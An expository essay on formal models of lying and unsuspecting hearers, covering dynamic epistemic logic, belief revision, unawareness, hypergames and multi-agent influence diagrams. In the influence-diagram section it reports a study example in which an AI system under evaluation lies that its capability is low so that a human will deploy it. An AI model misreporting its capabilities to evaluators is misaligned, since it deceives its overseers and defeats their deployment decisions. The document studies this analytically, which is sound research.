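Ann's assurance to Bob is an event too, but the simplest way to model announcements doesn't work for lies. In the logic of public announcements, everyone trusts the speaker completely, and the update deletes every box where the statement is false. If Ann falsely says that the key is in the drawer, the update deletes the real situation, as van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues show in *On the Logic of Lying*. The update for a lie must instead keep all the boxes and remove some of the hearer's arrows.

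The model that van Ditmarsch proposed in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) includes the speaker as well. When Ann says p, one of three events takes place:

- a truthful statement, with the precondition B_a p;
- a lie, with the precondition B_a ¬p;
- a bluff, with the precondition that Ann believes neither. Sakama and colleagues call this bullshit.

"Truthful" here means sincere, so an honest error counts as a truthful statement. Ann knows which event is taking place, so her arrow from each event leads back to that event. Bob's arrow from every event leads to the truthful statement, so a lie changes his arrows in the same way a sincere statement would.

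Suppose that Bob comes home unsure whether Ann has moved the key. He has arrows from each box to both boxes, while Ann has only loops. She then tells him that the key is in the drawer. Pairing two boxes with three events gives six combinations, but only two satisfy the preconditions: the key is gone and Ann is lying, or the key is in the drawer and she is truthful. Since Bob takes her to be truthful, all his arrows now lead to the box with the key in the drawer. Ann's lie therefore produces the same two-box picture as a hidden event alone does when Bob suspects nothing.

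If Bob suspected nothing before Ann lied, the same calculation leaves everyone's beliefs about the key unchanged, although the lie may stop Bob from looking for himself.

The logic also has a rule for predicting what a deceived hearer will believe. Writing [event] q for "q is true after the event", the rule is:

[lie] B_b q ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [truthful statement] q)

After Ann lies to Bob that p, he believes q exactly when he already believed that a truthful statement of p would make q true. A program that can predict how an honest remark would change Bob's beliefs can therefore predict how a lie would change them.

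Van Ditmarsch shows why Ann's lie can't be represented as a false announcement, by someone outside the model, that Ann believes p. The update would remove Ann's arrows as well as Bob's, so she would believe both her own lie and the truth it contradicts. He also admits that his model leaves out intention and can't distinguish Ann's lying to Bob from an event that the two of them merely observe differently.

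### Three hearers learn the truth

Suppose a neighbour later tells Bob that the key is gone. What Bob then believes depends on how he treats news that contradicts his beliefs. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes credulous, sceptical and revising hearers.

A credulous hearer accepts whatever he is told. The neighbour's news removes Bob's arrows to any box where the key is in the drawer. His only arrow leads to such a box, so he is left with none, and an agent with no arrows believes every statement. A program in this state will answer yes if we ask whether the key is in the drawer, whether the key is gone, or whether Bob has ever owned a key. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that a credulous hearer ends up with contradictory beliefs exactly when an announcement conflicts with what he already believes.

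They take this as support for Hannah Arendt's remark that constant lying destroys our ability to distinguish truth from falsehood. Like the people Arendt was describing, the credulous hearer can't learn from being told the truth. But the comparison is loose, because the hearer ends up believing everything, while those people end up refusing to believe anything.

The problem arises because the update can only remove possibilities. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that involves no lie. Alice believes she locked her office, and someone she trusts tells her that the door was open. In the standard logic, she now believes both that it was open and that it was not.

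A sceptical hearer avoids contradictions by rejecting any statement whose opposite he already believes. Bob believes that the key is in the drawer, so when the neighbour says it isn't, he rejects the statement and goes to the drawer anyway. In van Ditmarsch's model, Bob leaves open whether the neighbour is mistaken, bluffing or lying, so he now suspects the honest neighbour but not Ann.

Scepticism makes lying harder. The event model for a sceptical hearer has six events, because a truthful statement, a bluff and a lie each come in two versions: one that the hearer can accept and one that contradicts what he believes. Ann knows whether she is lying, but she can't tell whether Bob has accepted the lie unless she already knows what he believes.

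A revising hearer accepts the news and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. Bob stops believing the key is in the drawer and now believes it is gone. He is the only one of the three who recovers. The table also shows what would have happened if the neighbour had spoken before Ann.

| Hearer | Ann's lie, then the truth | The truth, then Ann's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | contradiction | contradiction |
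| Sceptical | believes the key is in the drawer | believes the key is gone |
| Revising | believes the key is gone | believes the key is in the drawer |

A sceptical hearer keeps believing whatever he heard first, while a revising hearer believes whatever he heard last. Revision lets a hearer recover from a lie, but it also lets a liar talk him out of the truth. Van Ditmarsch describes a scene from the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has lied before. A man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, so she concludes that the computer is wrong and gives him $800. The bank loses $500 even though she revised her beliefs consistently. A program therefore needs to weigh its sources against each other as well as revise its beliefs.

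### The order that makes recovery possible

A plausibility order ranks situations from most to least believable, so that a hearer, Bob, can revise his beliefs when they turn out to be false. Bob believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations. If he learns something that rules those out, he believes whatever is true in all the highest-ranked situations that remain.

The events have a ranking too. In van Ditmarsch's model, a charitable hearer ranks a truthful statement above a bluff and a bluff above a lie. To combine the two rankings, the program compares the events first and uses the old ranking of situations only to break ties, so the latest information takes priority over what Bob thought before.

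Suppose Bob thinks that keys usually stay where he leaves them, but that someone might have taken this one. After Ann says that it is in the drawer, he might rank the possibilities like this:

| Rank | The key | What Ann believes | Her statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the drawer | in the drawer | truthful |
| 2 | gone, taken by someone else | in the drawer | truthful but mistaken |
| 3 | in the drawer | no opinion | a bluff that happens to be right |
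| 4 | gone, taken by someone else | no opinion | a bluff |
| 5 | gone, taken by Ann | gone | a lie |

At first, Bob believes the possibility ranked 1. Then he opens the drawer and finds it empty, which rules out 1 and 3. He now believes the possibility ranked 2, that someone else took the key and Ann made an honest mistake. He is right that the key is not in the drawer, but he still wrongly thinks Ann was honest. He believes that she lied only after he finds the key in her coat and learns that she put it there.

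If Bob had been certain from the start that Ann knew where the key was, the table would not have included possibilities 2 to 4, and he would have known she had lied as soon as he saw the empty drawer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which an expert lies about a question everyone knows he can answer.

Seeing an empty drawer rules possibilities out for good, but a neighbour's word is weaker evidence. Bob might believe it while allowing that the neighbour could be wrong. In that case he reorders the possibilities without deleting any, and he can do this in two ways:

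- A lexicographic upgrade moves every possibility where the key is gone above every possibility where it is not. The new order is 2, 4, 5, 1, 3.
- A conservative upgrade moves only the best of them to the top. The new order is 2, 1, 3, 4, 5.

After either upgrade, Bob believes that the key is gone and that Ann was honestly mistaken. If he then learns that Ann did not believe what she told him, he can rule out possibilities 1 and 2. After a lexicographic upgrade, he now believes possibility 4, in which the key is still gone. After a conservative upgrade, he believes possibility 3, in which the key is in the drawer, so learning that Ann was insincere has restored the belief she wanted him to have. The lexicographic upgrade seems safer for a program that investigates lies.

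A plausibility order can only promote a possibility it already contains. For Bob to recover from his false belief, the event model has to rank "take" as less plausible than "nothing" for him, rather than leave "take" out. Leaving it out may represent Bob's state of mind accurately, but then no ranking will let the program show how he recovers.

Belardinelli and Zhang identify two further limits of plausibility models. The models can't represent people who are wrong about their own beliefs, such as an employer who sincerely professes equality between men and women but consistently favours one group when hiring. They also can't represent the effect of a hedged public announcement, such as "the key might be gone", which might make Bob suspend judgement without giving him any new belief about the facts. Belardinelli and Zhang propose an operation that works directly on boxes and arrows. If Bob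 believes p, the operation gives him new arrows to situations where p is false, and otherwise it does nothing. It can therefore restore a possibility that he had excluded, although they also find cases where it fails to remove the belief.

### What to retract once a lie is exposed

Bob has found the key in Ann's coat and knows that she put it there. He has to give up his belief that it was in the drawer and whatever he inferred from it, perhaps that he didn't need to search the coat and that he could unlock the shed that evening. In a plausibility model, he loses all these beliefs at once, because his beliefs are whatever is true in the top-ranked boxes. A program that stores its beliefs as a list, by contrast, has to record which entries each conclusion rests on, and withdraw the conclusion if those entries are removed and no other evidence supports it.

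Discovering a lie should not change beliefs that have nothing to do with it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the lying expert, the hearer has no opinion about an unrelated question. She ranks situations only by the expert's claim, so she is just as undecided about that question after learning that he was wrong.

Trust in the source is harder to handle, because the update does not change it. The ranking of truthful statements above bluffs and lies is part of the event model, and the program will use the same ranking the next time Ann speaks. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his agents can detect a lie but do not change how they treat the liar afterwards. He suggests models that keep a history, so that agents can consider how many lies they have detected.

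Without such a history, a designer has to change the ranking directly. Bob could rank lies first for anything Ann says about the key, but then she could mislead him with the truth. If she truthfully said that the key was in the shed, he would conclude that it was somewhere else. Ranking truthful statements and lies equally would be more cautious, because he would then draw no conclusion about the key from her word alone. How much to discount her other statements depends on how likely she is to be lying about those too. The program can discount them only if it has recorded that they came from her.

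Bob also has to give up the assumption that he and Ann agreed about the key. What should replace it depends on how he learned the truth. If Ann confesses, they now share the belief that the key is gone. If the neighbour tells Bob in private, Ann doesn't know that he has found out. The product update then gives the same three-box picture as when Bob secretly watches through the window. Bob knows that the key is gone, and Ann wrongly believes that he still expects to find it in the drawer. In the second case, a program that simply replaced "we both believe it is in the drawer" with "we both believe it is gone" would correct the old mistake but wrongly treat the new belief as shared.

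### Lies about what people believe and who exists

People can also lie about their own beliefs, and such a lie can become true. Van Ditmarsch shows this with a riddle in which Anne and Bill each privately hear a whole number, 0 or higher, and both know that their numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill infers that she doesn't have 0, since she would then know that he had 1. He still can't tell whether she has 2 or 4, but he lies and says that he knows. Anne knows that Bill has either 1 or 3. If he had 1, he could have worked out from her remark that she had 2, so she wrongly concludes that he has 1 and sincerely says that she knows his number. If she had 4, she would know that Bill had 3 or 5 and couldn't have worked out her number either way, so she could not have believed him. Bill therefore realises that she has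 2, the number he had falsely claimed to know.

A program that detects Bill's lie should therefore record that he did not know Anne's number when he spoke, not that he doesn't know it now. A related problem arises when Ann tells Bob, "The key is in the drawer, but you don't believe it." If Bob believes the first half, the second becomes false. The lie has succeeded once Bob believes the key is in the drawer, even though he can't then consistently believe the whole sentence.

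The product update keeps the same agents throughout, so it can't represent a lie about an invented person. *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) extends it so that an event can add or remove agents with only some of the others noticing. The paper applies this extension to Julia Donaldson's children's book *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse frightens off a fox by describing a monster it has made up.

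The event model for the lie has two events: the real one, in which nobody arrives, and the one the fox believes is happening, in which a gruffalo that likes to eat foxes comes into existence. After the update, the fox believes that the gruffalo exists and has beliefs of its own. The mouse believes that there is no gruffalo, but that the fox believes in one.

The program must then determine what else the gruffalo believes, such as whether it believes that grass is green. In Singh and colleagues' system, an event can give a new agent specific beliefs, and the agent adopts other beliefs shared by the observers of its arrival. The same method can represent a real arrival or departure that only some people see. One drawback is that agents no longer always know what they do not believe.

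When a lie is exposed, a program has to retract more if the lie invented a person than if it was about a key. Suppose Ann tells Bob that a lodger called Mr Green has moved in and borrowed the key. Bob may then form beliefs about what Mr Green wants, what he knows and when he will return. When the lie comes out, the program has to remove Mr Green from Bob's beliefs, along with everything attributed to him.

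### How the costs grow

Every update multiplies the number of boxes by the number of events, except where a precondition rules out a combination. One hidden event turned the single box in the key story into two. After 20 hidden events, each with two boxes in its event model, there could be 2^20, or more than a million. The number is often much smaller. After Ann's lie, for example, only two of the six combinations remained. A program can also merge boxes if no statement about facts or beliefs distinguishes them.

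Even checking whether a single statement is true can take a lot of computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it takes polynomial time if all the events are public announcements. With event models in general, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

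Planning is harder still. A planner has a starting picture, a list of possible actions and a goal, such as "Bob believes that the key is in the drawer and Ann knows that it is not". It has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether such a sequence exists. *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* proves that for any finite picture and any consistent statement, some event would make the statement true, but the planner may not be able to produce that event with the actions on its list.

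Logicians have tried to find out how simple actions must be for planning to be decidable. Planning is decidable if the actions' preconditions and effects concern only facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled an open case by proving that planning with two or more agents is undecidable even if actions never change facts and their preconditions contain no nested beliefs.

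The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with a finite set of tiles. Each tile has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, and can be used as often as needed. The aim is to lay tiles in a row so that the whole top line reads the same as the whole bottom line. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether this is possible. Achilleos turns each set into a planning problem, where the actions first build two chains of boxes, one for each line, and then remove matching symbols from the ends. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so no algorithm can tell for every such planning problem whether a plan exists.

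This matters for lies because their preconditions depend on what the speaker believes. Ann can take the key from the drawer if it is there, but she can lie that it is there only if she believes it is gone. Adding lies can therefore take a planner out of the class known to be decidable. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use a simpler precondition for a lie, that the statement is false, which would keep the planner inside that class. But this treats the speaker as always right about the facts, so the planner could no longer represent Ann making an honest mistake, or lying and turning out to be right.

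Another approach is to limit how agents reason about each other. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, make planning decidable by adding a rule that prevents unbounded reasoning about what others know. Their logic covers knowledge, which cannot be false, so the result does not directly apply to a planner that has to represent a deceived Bob. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) instead limits how many levels of nested belief the planner considers, and simplifies its pictures of what agents believe to match. This suits ordinary deception better, since a few levels are enough to represent someone who suspects nothing. But the planner could miss plans that depend on what Ann and Bob know about each other's deceptions.

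## Modelling an agent that does not suspect it is being misled

In the two-box picture, none of Bob's arrows leads to a situation in which Ann is lying, but the picture doesn't show why. He may know that people lie but not consider it here, or he may never have imagined a trick like Ann's. The reason determines what it would take for him to find out.

### Three conditions that look alike

Suppose Ann also left a similar key in place of the one she took. The table distinguishes three conditions Bob might be in.

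| Condition | Bob's state of mind | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of a falsehood | He is sure that his key is in the drawer. | A real situation that none of his arrows reaches |
| Gives deceit no weight | He knows that people take keys and lie about it, but he ignores the possibility. | A situation in which Ann is lying, with probability zero or a very low rank |
| Lacks the concept | It has never occurred to him that anyone could leave a decoy. | A limit on what his beliefs can be about |

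An agent can be certain of something false without trusting anyone. Bob could distrust everything Ann says and still be wrongly certain that the key is where he put it. He could also give no weight to the possibility of deceit and be right about everything, if Ann happened to be honest.

*The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) shows that if believing something means giving it probability 1, and the agent has one fixed probability function, then its beliefs follow exactly the rules of KD45, the usual rules for belief. The agent can still have false beliefs, but it gives probability zero to the situations in which it does.

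That is hard to undo. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each possibility by a factor that depends on how well that possibility explains the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero. Even a lot of evidence against Ann would not make this Bob suspect her. A designer who wants him to be able to start suspecting her can give deceit a small positive probability, or use a plausibility order that ranks it low without excluding it.

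*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of conception. Someone who lacks information doesn't know which event occurred, while someone who lacks the conception may never have thought of the event. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

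An unsuspecting agent may have ignored the possibility that it is being misled, or may never have conceived of it. It would usually act the same way in either case, but the two can differ when someone raises the possibility. If a neighbour asks Bob whether he is sure it's the right key, he can start to take the possibility seriously if he had only ignored it, but if he had never conceived of it, he first has to understand the question.

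### What Bob cannot believe about himself

While the deception works, the key isn't in the drawer but Bob believes it is. Ann believes both of these things, and a neighbour could too, but Bob can't believe both as long as his beliefs are consistent and he has access to them.

Let p stand for "the key is in the drawer" again, and suppose that Bob does believe "I believe p, and p is false". In symbols, B_b(B_b p ∧ ¬p). Then:

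1. B_b B_b p. He believes the first half, that he believes p.
2. B_b ¬p. He believes the second half, that p is false.
3. ¬B_b p. Since he believes ¬p and his beliefs are consistent, he does not believe p.
4. B_b ¬B_b p. Since he has access to his own non-beliefs, he believes that he does not believe p.

Lines 1 and 4 give him contradictory beliefs, which we ruled out. The argument holds for any p, so no such agent can pick out one of its current beliefs and believe it is false.

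The picture gives the same result. Because Bob's belief is false, the real box has no loop, but the rules about access to his beliefs require a loop at every box his arrows lead to. In those boxes, whatever he believes is true. Steinsvold (2020) points out in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty* that KD45 implies B(Bp → p), so the agent believes of each proposition that if he believes it, it is true. Bob therefore can't consider it possible that he is wrong about the key while he is certain of it.

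A closely related case is G. E. Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, works out which rules make this impossible to believe. Requiring the agent's beliefs to be consistent is not enough. In a model with two boxes, each with a single arrow to the other, it might be raining only in the second. The agent's arrow from the first box leads to the second, where it is raining and he doesn't believe it, so in the first box he believes Moore's sentence. He is wrong about both halves, because the first box is dry and he does believe that it is raining. Yamada shows that this cannot happen if the agent also has access to his own beliefs. A program that keeps a poor record of its own beliefs could therefore believe Moore's sentence.

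"Some of my beliefs are false" seems much more reasonable, and most people would agree with it about themselves. Steinsvold calls it the axiom of epistemic modesty and defends it by pointing to how often people, including scientists, have been wrong. But the standard possible-worlds model rules it out too. Every box that Bob considers possible has a loop, so all his beliefs are true there. "Some of my beliefs are false" is therefore false in every box he considers possible, so he can't believe it.

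Steinsvold offers two richer models that keep the KD45 rules and allow modesty:

- One changes the meaning of "there is a proposition that I falsely believe". To test whether this holds at a box, we may redraw the picture, provided that it still matches the original in everything except one proposition. The new picture can contain two copies of the same box, one for where Bob is and one for where he thinks he is. The proposition can be false in the first copy and true in the second, so the loop no longer gets in the way.
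- The other replaces arrows with neighbourhoods, in the mathematical sense of a region around a point. Bob believes whatever holds throughout some neighbourhood of his actual situation, leaving out that situation itself.

In the redrawn-picture model, for each of his beliefs, Bob believes that it is true, but he also believes that at least one of them is false. This second belief must be true if he holds it, because if all his beliefs were true, it would be true too, and so at least one of them would be false, which is a contradiction.

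It may be simpler to drop the assumption that Bob is certain of his beliefs. If he holds 100 unrelated beliefs with 99% confidence in each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. He can rely on each belief and still expect at least one to be wrong. But his beliefs are no longer closed, meaning that he does not believe everything that follows from them taken together.

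The rules allow Bob to believe that a source is unreliable, for example that Ann often lies. But that belief can force him to change others. If he thinks that one of the five things she told him today is false, he can't remain certain of all five.

Bob therefore can't protect himself by going through his beliefs and asking which ones are false, because he thinks they are all true. General doubt is more useful, since it gives him a reason to check what Ann told him, or the beliefs that would harm him most if they were false. He can also ask someone else to look, because another person can think that a particular belief of Bob's is false, and Bob can't think that while he holds it. A program could do the same by recording where its beliefs came from, checking a sample of them against the world, and letting a second program examine the record.

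### Why ordinary models leave no room for a missing concept

If Bob has never conceived of a decoy, checking won't help him, because he will open the drawer, see a key and be satisfied. Removing his arrows to every box with a decoy doesn't represent this correctly. In the resulting model, he believes that there is no decoy and believes that he believes it, but someone who has never thought about decoys has neither belief.

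Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They worked with the state-space models that economists use, in which an event is the set of states where something is true. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows E, and U(E) the set where he is unaware of it. One of their examples is a man who is having a house built and hasn't foreseen that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. (It comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who had failed to foresee this himself.) They asked three things of unawareness:

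- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If he is unaware of the rule about driveways, he doesn't know that it applies, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.
- **KU introspection:** KU(E) = ∅. He never knows that he is unaware of this particular rule, though he may well know that there are things he hasn't thought of.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ UU(E). If he is unaware of the rule, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

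Suppose he is unaware of E in some state. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection, "he does not know U(E)" is true in every state. In a state-space model, a statement that is true in every state corresponds to the whole set of states, which is the same event as "the key is in the drawer or it isn't". He therefore fails to know something trivially true. In ordinary models, everyone is assumed to know such truths, so nobody can be unaware of anything.

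Dropping that assumption does not help much. If we keep only the rule that someone who knows E also knows whatever E implies, then an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. If we require even less, only that someone who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself, then an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

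Economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting agents fail to recognise what they don't know. Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson to show the problem with this. If a man had broken in during the night, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had got in, the cat would have howled. Neither animal made a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson doesn't realise what the silence implies and still thinks a man, a dog or nobody could have come.

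Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he considers possible a case in which the dog barks and he does know. So he seems to be unaware of the human intruder. But this happens only in the state where nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Watson never knows that nobody came, and in every state he knows that he doesn't know it, so he counts as aware of that event. The model therefore makes him aware of his own unawareness of the intruder, which he is supposed to be unaware of.

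Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states for both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how things might be. An agent who has never thought of decoys should have descriptions in which "there is a decoy" is neither true nor false. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) shows that slightly weakening one of the theorem's axioms is enough to avoid its conclusion, and builds a model on partial states.

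### Awareness lists and layered spaces

Schipper compares several solutions using one example. A firm's shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce their value by $20 and has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. A buyer knows of the innovation but has never thought of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event he has in mind will happen, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of it.

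Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed awareness sets in 1988. Their model keeps the ordinary states, which here are the four combinations of the lawsuit happening or not and the innovation happening or not. At each state, it adds a list of the statements each agent is aware of. The owner's list contains statements about the lawsuit and none about the innovation. An agent explicitly knows a statement if it is true in every state he considers possible and is on his list. Explicit belief works the same way, so Bob doesn't explicitly believe "There is no decoy" if it isn't on his list, even if it is true in every box he considers possible.

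These lists are flexible. They can also leave out consequences that an agent hasn't worked out, so the agent need not explicitly believe everything that follows from its explicit beliefs. Schipper objects that implicit knowledge is hard to interpret. It is as if Isaac Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. The model also describes the situation from outside, so if we gave it to the buyer to reason with, he would learn about the lawsuit.

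Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, instead use several state spaces, arranged in layers. In the share example there are four:

- The top space has four states, which describe both the lawsuit and the innovation.
- Below it are two smaller spaces, one that describes only the lawsuit and one that describes only the innovation.
- At the bottom is a space with a single state, which mentions neither.

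Every state has a simplified version in each space below it. From any state in the top space, the owner's arrows lead to both states of the lawsuit space, so he is unsure about the lawsuit and cannot consider the innovation, which that space leaves out. From the lawsuit space, the buyer's arrows lead to the bottom space, so the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Likewise, the buyer is unsure about the innovation, cannot consider the lawsuit, and knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation.

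No single space is both the analyst's description and the agent's, so the argument of Dekel and colleagues no longer applies. Heifetz and colleagues report that the model has strong properties of knowledge and meets all the requirements for unawareness proposed by then. It also contains each agent's own view, so a program can reason as the owner does by using only the lawsuit space and the bottom space.

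In the example, the owner thinks a share is worth at most $100 and the buyer thinks it is worth at least $100, so both want to trade at that price. Neither has reason to wonder why the other is keen to trade, because each thinks the other values the share at exactly $100. Each also withholds what he knows, so each is an unsuspecting victim of the other.

An awareness list is easier to add to a program that already keeps a record of Bob's beliefs, but the layered model is better for predicting how he will reason. With either one, the program can't find out whether Bob is aware of decoys by asking him, because the question would make him aware of them.

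### Playing a game that isn't being played

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to analyse conflicts in which the parties misunderstand the situation. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that the players agree on who is playing, what each can do and what each wants. A hypergame gives each player a separate version of the game, which can differ from the others in any of these respects. Bennett ranked outcomes from better to worse because numbers are hard to assign in real conflicts, though later hypergames may also use numerical payoffs.

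*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates the idea with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't realise that scissors is allowed. Paper then looks unbeatable to him, and an opponent who knows this can win every time. Bennett called such an outcome strategic surprise. The classic application is his 1979 analysis, with Malcolm Dando, of the fall of France in 1940, when the main German attack came through the Ardennes, where the French did not expect it. A player can also believe the game contains more than it does, like the fox who believes in the gruffalo and so has an extra player in his version of the game.

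In a level-zero hypergame, all players see the same game. At the first level, they see different games but nobody realises it. At the second level, at least one player knows that someone else sees a different game. At the third, players also consider what others think about those differences.

Here is an example with Ann and Bob. Bob's bicycle is in the shed, and Ann has the key. That evening Bob can go out or stay home, and Ann can stay in her room or go to the shed. Bob thinks that the key is in the drawer and that Ann would have a pointless walk. He therefore sees this game, with his payoff first:

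| Bob's version | Ann stays in | Ann goes to the shed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob goes out | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Bob stays home | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Ann actually means to take the bicycle. If Bob is out, she will get away with it, and if he is home, he will catch her:

| The real game | Ann stays in | Ann goes to the shed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob goes out | 3, 2 | −5, 5 |
| Bob stays home | 1, 2 | 2, −3 |

In Bob's version of the game, going out is better for him whatever Ann does, so he goes out. Ann knows which game he has in mind, so she predicts his choice and takes the bicycle. She gets 5 and he gets −5.

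If Bob knew the real game and Ann knew that he did, neither could settle on one choice. If Bob were sure to go out, Ann would go to the shed; if she were sure to go, he would stay home; and so on in a cycle. In the only equilibrium, Bob stays home with probability 3/8 and Ann goes to the shed with probability 2/9, which gives Ann an average payoff of 2 and Bob about 1.2. Bob's mistake therefore raises Ann's payoff by 3 points and lowers his by more than 6. Ann also has to know about the mistake, because if she thought he understood the game, she would expect no more from going to the shed than from staying in.

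Bob should stay home if he thinks the chance that Ann has the key and will use it exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. A later version of the theory, the hypergame normal form, allows for this uncertainty by letting a player assign weights to several games that the opponent may be playing. An unsuspecting Bob gives the real game a weight of zero and goes out. He would also go out if he had no concept of theft, and we can't tell from a table of payoffs which reason applies.

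In a hypergame, the players' choices count as an equilibrium only if they are an equilibrium in every player's version of the game. No such equilibrium exists here, because the only equilibrium in Bob's version is that he goes out and Ann stays in, and in the real game she would then rather go to the shed. This concept suits misunderstandings that nobody has reason to notice. To predict a deception that will surprise its victim, here Bob, it is better to work out what he will do in his own version of the game and then find Ann's best reply.

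Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that apply hypergames to artificial agents, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics. They found that practical systems often simplify the theory, and that designers have no standard formal language for describing hypergames.

### Disagreeing about how the world works

A player can also be wrong about who observes what before acting. The tables for Ann and Bob leave this out, but influence diagrams show it. They contain variables for chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows for what affects what and for what each agent sees before deciding. In the usual version for several agents, the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), everyone knows the diagram and knows that the others know it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Its model is a set of diagrams, each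 with the probabilities that every agent assigns to the diagrams in the set. Each agent must be certain of its own beliefs.

Their example is a test of an AI system whose capability is high with probability 10% and low with probability 90%. The system reports its capability, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. It gets 1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. The two sides disagree about the rest:

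| | The real test | What the AI system believes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether it is honest | To see whether it is dangerous |
| What the human sees | Its capability and its report | Only its report |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if its capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |

The human understands all this, including the system's mistake. The system believes that they both share its version of the game. Two diagrams are enough to record the endless series of nested beliefs. In the first, which shows the real game, the human is certain that the first diagram is correct and the system is certain that the second is. In the second, which shows the system's version, both are certain that the second is correct. This has the same structure as the two-box picture, except that each box now contains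 an entire game.

Game theorists usually avoid such cases by assuming a common prior, which means that all agents start from the same probabilities and then receive different information. That assumption can't hold here because the system is certain of the wrong diagram whichever one is real. A common prior would therefore have to give the real diagram probability zero, and the human could never have become certain of it by updating.

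Dropping the common prior causes a problem for Nash equilibrium, the standard idea that each agent's plan should be a best response to the others' plans. A plan has to cover both diagrams, but the human is certain that the real one applies, so anything she plans to do in the other counts as a best response, even deciding at random. An equilibrium can therefore include a system that expects her to decide at random, even though it believes that she is rational and that she shares its view of the test.

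Foxabbott and colleagues solve this by stopping the nested beliefs at a finite depth and working upwards. In the example they assume that the system believes the human expects a truthful report. The calculation then has three steps:

1. In the system's version, the human's best response to truthful reports is to deploy it only if it reports low capability.
2. The system's best response to that is always to report low capability.
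3. The real human predicts this. She can see its capability, so she deploys it only if the report is true.

When the system's capability is low, its report is true and the human deploys it. When its capability is high, it lies and she doesn't deploy it. The lie fails because the system is wrong about what she can see. It expects a payoff of 1 every time, but its average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest report would always have earned it 1.

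The method gives sensible answers, but they depend on the assumption the modeller supplies at the bottom. It also requires each agent to give some weight to a diagram that covers any observation it might encounter, so that it always has a plan. An agent that lacks the relevant concept may not meet this requirement, and the model does not specify what such an agent would do when it sees something none of its diagrams allows for.

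### Beliefs that a model must leave out

A designer might hope to avoid such gaps by building a model with every possible state of mind in it, so that whatever Ann and Bob come to believe about each other is already there. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, prove that in an important sense this is impossible. They use "assumption" for a person's strongest belief, the one that implies all his other beliefs. The proof is built on this sentence:

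*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Ann thinks Bob's assumption is "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". If she does believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes about her is true, so in her view his assumption is right. If she does not believe that it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes about her is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have these beliefs.

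Counting states shows why the problem arises with two people. In these models, Ann assumes a set of Bob's states of mind if those are exactly the ones she considers possible. If Bob has two states, Ann could assume either one or both, so she needs three states. Bob could then assume any of seven sets of Ann's states, so he needs seven states. Ann then needs 127, and one of them always needs more. Infinite models have the same problem, because an infinite set also has more subsets than members.

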